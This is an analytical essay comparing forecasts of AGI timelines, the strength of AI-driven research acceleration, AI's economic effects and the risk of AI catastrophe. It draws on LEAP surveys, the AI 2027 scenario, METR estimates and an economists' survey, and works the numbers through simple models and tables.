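By spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave almost the same dates for AGI, with the superforecasters slightly earlier. This suggests that experts and superforecasters had not disagreed simply because they are different kinds of people, since the gap should then have lasted.

Some of this may come from a change in who counts as an expert, because LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's AI experts were a small, specialized group. But that can't explain why the same superforecasters raised their rating of AI's likely impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026, by about twice as much as the experts did. Temperament doesn't change in nine months, so they were probably responding to what AI could now do.

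People can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. In 2023, the two sides of the adversarial collaboration gave nearly identical odds of powerful AI by 2100, but their odds of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. So the tournament's gap on extinction could remain even though the gap on dates has closed.

On dates, the widest gap is now between LEAP and the scenario writers. The typical LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while in November even the most cautious of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave TED-AI a 35% chance before 2028. Being a superforecaster doesn't determine which side a person is on, since LEAP's superforecasters are on one side and Lifland, who has an excellent forecasting record, is on the other. Timing may account for part of the gap, because the panel answered six months before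 METR's report on Anthropic. LEAP's organisers plan to repeat their earlier questions, and if the panel's dates move sharply, the disagreement will have depended more on when people answered than on who they were.

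## Do they disagree about AI speeding up AI research?

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives within a year of automated coding, while the typical LEAP expert expects about two decades between AI that can complete a day-long software task and AGI. Once AI does AI research, better AI should produce still better AI sooner, and *AI 2027* predicts that this feedback loop will be very strong. That prediction could account for much of the difference.

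In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, because designing machines is intellectual work. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Sceptics mostly accept that AI can help build better AI, but dispute that an explosion is certain to follow. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement.

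### The simplest model

Let *R* be all the research effort so far and *S* the quality of the software, and suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent *r* is the return to research. It is low when good ideas are getting hard to find. Suppose also that AIs do all the research, and that the amount they do each month grows in proportion to *S*, because better software puts more or cleverer researchers on the same chips. In suitable units, total effort then grows at the rate

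dR/dt = R^r

and each doubling of *R* takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. For r = 1.2 that is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87.

| r | Each doubling of effort, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 6 months |

With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only 1 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 months, so the formula gives infinite growth on a definite date. Real software can't improve forever, so the formula must fail before that date.

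How fast the loop starts matters as much as whether it accelerates, which depends on whether r is above 1. Ten doublings multiply total effort by about 1,000. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten happen within two years even with r = 0.8, although growth slows throughout. If the first takes a year, they take about six years even with r = 1.2.

### How large is the return to research?

When progress has been steady, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take both from earlier studies. Training methods have become about three times as efficient each year, and companies' research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year:

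r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This puts *r* exactly on the dividing line only because the inputs are so rough. The estimates of efficiency growth they list for advanced models run from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training only, to tenfold, for the whole process. With the same growth in effort, these give values of *r* from 0.8 to 2.1. Effort is also hard to measure, since outsiders don't know how the companies divide their spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower than these values.

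The simple model also assumes that research effort grows as fast as software quality, but it grows more slowly while people still do part of the work. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research productivity, which requires each point to raise productivity by about 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises productivity by about 50%, and the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

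By that calculation, AI is speeding up research but the acceleration would fade without more chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues add that the 9% has been rising. The conclusion is also fragile, because replacing r = 1 with 2.1 gives

2.1 × 0.6 ≈ 1.3

which is more than enough. Naam, who uses the same model, reaches a much more sceptical result, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' own central figures require it to be only about 1.7 times stronger. In a METR note that is also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine economists, describe the calculation as "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

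### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a fast takeoff is that AI research requires testing ideas, and tests need computing power. A company could make many copies of its automated researchers, but they would still have to share the data centres it had.

How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for missing chips. Suppose research effort depends on labour *L* and computing power for experiments *E* as follows:

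effort = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

If *L* and *E* both start at 1, effort is 1. Raising *L* to 1,000 while *E* stays at 1 raises effort only to 1.998, so a thousand times as many researchers produce slightly less than twice the effort. If labour could fully replace computing power, with effort equal to (L + E) / 2, the same increase would raise effort about 500-fold.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which case is closer to the truth, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A year later, in the larger paper they co-wrote, they called these findings inconclusive.

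Chips appear to be scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, the company restricted where staff could run its Astra model, and within a week the number of chips working on Astra-class training fell by 59.2%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), training of other models rose at once and used about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, but this doesn't show how valuable those experiments were. The most valuable ones may already have had all the chips they needed.

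One reply to the objection is that computing power isn't fixed. The total for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would more than double it during the nine months of takeoff in *AI 2027*. The scenario's original takeoff model left this growth out. Another reply is that more efficient methods let a company repeat an experiment on fewer chips. But this helps only if small experiments remain informative as the final models get bigger, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do.

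Lifland largely accepts the objection for coding. He told AXRP that in the AI Futures Project's model, unlimited coding labour alone gives a speed-up of perhaps 15 times, because someone still has to decide what to test and then wait for the results. But he argues that AI will also get better at choosing what to test.

### Research judgment

Researchers call this ability "research taste", which includes choosing experiments, interpreting them and setting the overall direction. In Lifland's model, a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much out of the same chips, so better taste partly makes up for the shortage of computing power. If a very fast takeoff happens, he expects it to come mostly from better taste.

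The model has two main parameters, *M* and *β*. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^*M*, through better taste. Each further tenfold gain requires 10^*β* times as much accumulated research. Progress accelerates if *M* is greater than *β*. This is the simple model with *β* = 1/r, except that *M* can differ from 1.

The AI Futures Project estimates *β* from the history of AI since the early 2010s. To estimate *M*, which is harder, the team asks people at AI companies how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. In August 2026, Lifland's figure was about four times. The team then estimates how quickly AI will cross that range, based on how quickly it did so in other fields. Lifland said the rate at which taste improves as AI becomes more capable "essentially hasn't been studied at all", at least in public.

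In August, Halstead pointed to preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train AI on. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote between January and August, and people still set its research priorities. But that share is a poor measure of influence, because a good decision about what to test next may take only one sentence.

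If AI helps with only some parts of the work, progress may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses half of a chip's capacity. AI might improve it very quickly, but by at most a factor of two. After that, progress depends on whatever AI is still bad at.

### Time to retrain

An AI that discovers a better training method doesn't become more capable until someone trains a new model with it. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its model until August 2026, when it added training runs and found that takeoff became somewhat slower.

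In the simple model, with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of four months, the sixth doubling would take two months and later ones even less. If every doubling needs a new training run of at least two months, doublings stop getting shorter at that point. Ten doublings then take about 25 months instead of 23, but growth never becomes infinite, as it otherwise would in the formula after about 31 months. So the need to retrain does little to rule out an explosion that takes two years, but it does rule out one within days or weeks, unless a company can fit many doublings into one run or improve a model without retraining it.

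### From automated coding to superintelligence

For *AI 2027*, the team estimated how long each step would take human researchers without AI, then divided by the speed-up from AI. Lifland gave the example, from memory, of a step that would take people three years. If AI made them five times as fast, it would take about seven months. The accuracy of that result depends on the three-year estimate. Lifland considers this the method's biggest weakness, because it's hard even to know how to ask anyone for such a number.

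He now expects slower progress than the scenario describes. He told AXRP that his median estimate for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence is two years and his 80th percentile is ten years, "or maybe a bit more". He defines superintelligence strictly, as an AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human.

Subtracting one of a forecaster's median dates from another usually gives the wrong figure for the takeoff they expect. At the time of the interview, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was roughly 1.25 years. The wait for the Automated Coder and the wait from there to TED-AI both have a long tail of late outcomes, and together these tails push the median date for TED-AI back further. He also thinks the two waits are correlated. If coding turns out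 to be easy to automate, the rest of AI research probably will be too, so an early Automated Coder makes a fast takeoff more likely.

There is no matching number from LEAP. The organisers designed its fourth survey (Wave 4), which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, around the possibility that AI research speeds itself up. But the results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted are all indirect:

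| Question | Latest figure at the time | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems | – | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Market value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires at top technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | About the same through 2040 |
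| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
| Three companies with at most five staff, each worth $10 billion or more | – | Even odds by the end of 2032 |

These forecasters seem to expect steady growth. Someone who thought AI would probably take over AI research before 2030 would presumably predict a rise of more than 40% in the value per employee. The data-centre forecast implies growth of about 17% a year, so AI computing power would have to grow mainly through better chips or by taking capacity from other uses.

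Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming test, the score the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. The test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them. Still, the experts had underestimated the ability most relevant to speeding up AI research.

None of this shows whether LEAP's experts think the loop is weak. They might instead expect it to start late, with AI taking over research in the 2040s and AGI following within a year or two. Either belief would fit a median of 2050, but they imply very different amounts of warning. A survey could distinguish them by asking how long after a company automates its coding AGI will arrive.

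### What the companies have measured

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

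A rough calculation shows what such a percentage could mean for the loop. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9

times as fast. In *AI 2027* the superhuman AI researcher makes algorithmic progress 25 times as fast. To reach that in the same way, AI would have to do 96% of the work, including the parts it now does worst. And 46% is a generous figure to start from, since it covers tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded in the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

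AI labour has grown much faster than the success rate. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. The median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so AI labour may not have been the cause.

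Estimates of how much AI speeds up individuals vary with what they measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's figure of about 4 times for its own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity. The productivity gain is much smaller than the increase in code because writing code is only part of research and some of the extra code is worth little.

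Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's survey for its small sample and its framing. It also noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

METR's November investigation tried to measure the pace of progress itself. Its estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. With METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, a figure of 1.4 would put AI's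 contribution at

1 + 0.8 × (1.4 − 1) ≈ 1.3

instead of the 1.7 that persuaded Lifland and colleagues to move their dates. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

Even if the figure of 1.7 is accurate, it would not settle the main dispute. AI could make research 1.7 times as fast and then keep it at that speed, if each new model only made up for the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. To show that the loop sustains itself, METR would have to find that the speed-up rises from one generation of models to the next by more than growth in chips and staff can explain. So far it has published one estimate of the speed-up, for one company.

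## If AI becomes very capable, do they agree on what happens to the economy?

Even if a feedback loop inside AI companies produced very capable AI, it would still be unclear what hospitals, factories and offices would do with it. In *AI 2040*, the plan from the group behind *AI 2027*, the economy roughly doubles every year during the 2030s, which the group considers slow. By contrast, economists who were told to assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 gave a median forecast of 3.5% annual growth for the late 2040s, a rate at which the American economy would take 20 years to double.

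### One survey, three futures

The economists' figure comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for this made little difference.

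Participants forecast the American economy as they expected it to be, and then again under three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

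The scenarios specify what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, but not how widely it is used. The survey can therefore measure beliefs about capability separately from beliefs about deployment and its effects.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. The odds for slow progress may already be out of date. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, which suggests that AI had come close to the slow scenario's programming standard by early 2026.

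The economists' median forecasts for 2050 change with the scenario, but not dramatically:

| Economists' median for 2050 | Recent level | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output per hour worked | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment | – | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 25% | 45% | 62% |
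| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |

Unemployment barely rises because many people who lose their jobs would stop looking for work, and so would no longer count as unemployed. The share of adults who work or want to work, called the participation rate, shows this better. It was about 62% in early 2026, and by 2050 the economists expect 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55% in the rapid one. With 270 million Americans aged 16 or over, the difference is

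(0.592 − 0.550) × 270 million ≈ 11 million people

which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

The other groups broadly agree with the economists. Each cell below gives a group's overall forecast for 2050, followed by its forecast under the rapid scenario:

| Group | Annual economic growth | Participation rate | Wealth held by the richest 10% |
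|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% → 3.5% | 58.3% → 55% | 75% → 80% |
| AI experts | 3% → 5.3% | 60% → 54% | 75% → 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% → 4% | 58.2% → 54.6% | 74.5% → 75% |
| Public | 2.8% → 4.5% | 60% → 57.7% | 75% → 80% |

In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect faster growth than economists do but a lower median household income ($95,000), because they think more of the gains will go to owners of capital.

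All these outcomes have precedents. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth held about 80% of wealth in the late 1930s. The economists are much less sure about the rapid scenario, though. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for that scenario and found about a 14% chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050 and a 10% chance that growth would exceed 8.4%.

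Some answers suggest participants didn't take the rapid scenario literally. Economists expected white-collar workers to still make up about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, even though in that scenario AI had surpassed all clerical workers and paralegals twenty years earlier. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

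### Different odds or different effects?

Two economists can disagree about growth because they give different odds of rapid AI progress or because they expect different effects from it. If both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 6% with it, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 4%, and the difference comes entirely from the odds. If both give it a 50% chance, but one expects 6% growth to follow and the other 3%, their forecasts are 4% and 2.5%, because they expect different effects.

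Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first kind of disagreement was the main one: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread. They began by fitting a curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, once for growth overall and once for growth in the rapid scenario. An economist's overall forecast has to be a mixture,

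overall = p × rapid + (1 − p) × slow or moderate

where *p* is that economist's probability of rapid progress. Knowing *p* and the first two curves, they could work out the average and spread of the third.

They then pooled the curves. In the pool, one first draws a scenario according to the economists' combined odds, then an economist, and finally an outcome from that economist's curve for that scenario. The total variance of these outcomes has four parts:

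| Where the variance comes from | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
| Economists expecting different effects in the same scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
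| Economists giving different odds of rapid progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between economists. For growth in 2030, differences in expected effects account for 98% of that disagreement (16.1 / (16.1 + 0.3)). The first row is much larger than either, so the typical economist's own uncertainty about the economy is greater than the disagreement between economists.

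The odds of each scenario have little effect on the overall growth forecast because the typical forecast changes little between scenarios. For 2030, the economists' median growth forecasts were 2%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. Growth forecasts within the rapid scenario varied much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points.

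A second sample supports the same conclusion. LEAP's organisers asked their own panel a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the first sample, but the median forecast for growth in 2030 was still 2.5%.

### How far the result can be trusted

The economists in the survey mostly agreed that rapid progress was unlikely, which limits how much differences in their odds could contribute to their disagreement about growth. If half of a panel gave rapid progress a 10% chance and half gave it 90%, and everyone still expected it to add one point to growth on average, the variance from different odds would be 0.4² × 1² = 0.16. In the real survey, differences in the expected effects of rapid progress contributed about 0.36, so the odds would account for roughly 30% of the disagreement instead of 2%. However, people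 who give 90% would probably also expect much larger effects, which would increase the variance from differences in expected effects too.

The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave low and high forecasts only for the rapid scenario and overall. So if two economists disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate, the calculation treats their resulting difference in growth forecasts as a disagreement about effects. The error is probably small. The economists' probabilities of slow progress had a standard deviation of about 0.3, and growth differs by 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, so this disagreement adds a variance of about (0.3 × 0.6)² ≈ 0.03, or between 1% and 2% of the total.

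A more serious problem is that people can picture different AIs when they read the same description. One economist may imagine AI that barely meets the rapid scenario's standard, while another imagines something close to superintelligence. If they forecast different growth as a result, the calculation treats their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because participants who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

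The scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 but not over the following twenty years, when one economist may expect AI to stall and another may expect it to far surpass people. Some of the 39.7% for participation in 2050 could therefore be disagreement about later AI progress. The 2030 results are better evidence that economists disagree about AI's effects, but the researchers had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the curves didn't fit together.

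### Where 30% growth would come from

Some economic models give growth of around 30% a year, which would double the economy every 2.6 years. No group in the survey forecast anything close to that. The high growth in these models comes from the assumption that AI can replace human labour almost everywhere.

A textbook formula shows why that assumption matters:

output = K^0.35 × L^0.65

Here *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. Doubling capital without adding workers multiplies output by 2^0.35, or about 1.27, because there aren't enough people to use all the new machines. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles both inputs and therefore output. The extra output can pay for more machines, so growth is limited mainly by how fast machines can make more machines. Growth accelerates further if AI also does the research that improves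 the machines.

According to Sarma and colleagues, GATE (Erdil et al., 2025) combines this kind of reasoning with a forecast of AI's capabilities. In 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu, who both worked on GATE, gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They listed regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling AI as possible obstacles, so even people who build such models don't treat explosive growth as certain.

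The economists' forecasts imply that AI would replace much less labour than the narrative scenarios do. For 2050, they forecast an economy of $54.7 trillion in their rapid scenario, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. If AI did a share *x* of all work for free and people moved to the remaining work, output would be multiplied by 1 / (1 − *x*), so a 25% increase requires *x* to be 20%. This calculation is crude, but 20% is a surprisingly small share for AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

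*AI 2027* assumes that AI would end the shortage of workers by building robots. In the scenario, factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The American labour force is about 167 million people, so building one robot for each of them would take 14 years at that rate, or less than three and a half years if production doubled every year. Whether the economy changes within years or decades therefore depends on how fast the factories can multiply. The economists who forecast modest growth mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres among their reasons.

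### The case for slow diffusion

The reason economists gave most often was that new technology takes a long time to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Narayanan and Kapoor develop this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages. Something different limits how fast each stage can go, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. This is their median outcome, and they put no probabilities on it.

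They think better AI wouldn't remove these limits. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that their forecast of slow change doesn't depend on AI reaching a plateau. Its example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the harm done by the delay. A smarter computer wouldn't help much, because the hard part is getting many organisations to change together. When members of the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025.

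Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. In their main example, medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. If discovery and trials each took six years, instant discovery would only halve the total.

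The restatement puts more emphasis on removing the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who cite clinical trials as an obstacle without asking whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster. If such reforms succeeded, change would come sooner than the 2025 essay suggests. The slow-diffusion forecast therefore depends partly on how well institutions will reform themselves.

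### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect faster change reply that very capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own use. Competition between companies and countries would add pressure to adopt it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a community of AI researchers and others who expect superintelligence to transform the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in a decade.

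This reply works better against some obstacles than others. An AI that can do any office job could presumably rewrite old software, train staff and redesign a company's procedures. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. But a drug regulator can refuse to accept simulated patients, however good the simulation, and AI can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

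In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments each fear falling behind the other, so they get around this obstacle by exempting robot factories in special economic zones from the usual restrictions. Its writers therefore seem to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that rules can slow AI down, but they expect governments to lift them. An economist who expects governments to be more cautious could accept all of the scenario's claims about AI's abilities and still reject its growth rate.

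### Adoption and growth so far

Many people use AI, but only for a small part of their work. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares the 40% of American adults who used generative AI with the 0.5–3.5% of working hours in which they used it. The economists in the survey expected the share of hours to reach 10% in 2030, while LEAP's typical expert expected 18%.

Programmers have adopted AI much faster, so software is a useful early test. Narayanan says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that they release software only moderately faster and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same elsewhere, with AI doing every task that someone can specify and people remaining the bottleneck because they do the work between those tasks. Software companies face few of the legal obstacles that hospitals do, so a modest gain in software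 is good evidence against instant transformation, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could also do the work between tasks.

Experiments on individual tasks have given mixed results. According to Sarma and colleagues, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but worse work on tasks outside them. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's later study found a speed-up, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

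The evidence on jobs is also unclear. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

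National growth figures show no transformation yet. The American economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, rose by about 1% a year. Investment has changed more. Five large technology companies spent $448 billion on capital investment in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of American output, though not all of it was for AI or in the United States.

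Weak growth now is to be expected whether AI eventually adds one percentage point to growth or thirty, because companies often spend years on training and reorganisation before a new technology raises their measured output. The share of working hours that involve AI should be more informative over the next few years. The economists' median forecast for 2030 is 8% if AI progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid, so the actual share will help show whether adoption follows capability as closely as they expect.

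## If AI becomes very capable, do they agree on the risk of catastrophe?

Some of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey added a warning to their growth forecasts. Rapid AI progress, they wrote, might also bring war, social collapse or human extinction. LEAP's ninth survey (Wave 9), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked how likely the worst outcomes are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. Panellists gave the odds that AI would cause one, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress:

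| Median expert's odds of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two scenarios are much like those in the economists' survey: in one, AI is a capable assistant, and in the other, it at least matches the best people. The Institute describes the difference in risk between them as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

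Even in the rapid scenario, the typical expert expects most of the danger to come late. Only one of the ten percentage points of risk falls before the end of 2030, and five fall after 2050. In *AI 2027*, most people are dead by the middle of 2030. So an expert can accept that AI will become as capable as *AI 2027* describes and still disagree with its account of the next few years.

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. With rapid progress, their median was 15%, and they attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, they attributed about 30% of the risk to AI. AI's part was 2%, which implies a total of nearly 7% (2% / 0.30). Subtracting AI's part leaves about 5% in both cases, so the typical expert doesn't seem to think that rapid progress would do much to prevent or cause other disasters. Some panellists doubted that anyone can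 separate AI risk from other risks, arguing that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine.

### Smaller disasters and government action

LEAP's experts think a serious accident is much more likely than a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters put even odds on its coming by 2035. For the typical expert, that makes the unconditional chance by 2035 about

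0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31

or 31%. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

These events are much smaller than LEAP's catastrophe, which would kill some 800 million people, 16 million times the smaller event's threshold of 50 deaths. Expecting them is therefore little reason to expect the catastrophe.

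Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models. Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its earlier Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected a later one saw such voluntary restraint as a substitute for government action.

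The speed of progress makes less difference to forecasts of more ordinary harms. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about 50% more. With rapid progress, the median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

### What a change of timeline would do

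If the typical expert came to expect rapid progress, how worried would they be? With *p* as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, and treating everything else as slow,

risk by 2100 = p × 10% + (1 − p) × 2%

LEAP's best-known figure for *p* is 23%, but titotal showed that this was a predicted share of votes and not a probability. When researchers asked for probabilities directly, the economists in Karger and colleagues' main sample gave an average of 14%, and LEAP's median economist gave 20%. The choice hardly matters:

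| Chance of rapid progress | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 23% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Someone who moved from 23% to complete certainty would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 3.8% to 10%. That is a large increase, but they would still consider a catastrophe unlikely.

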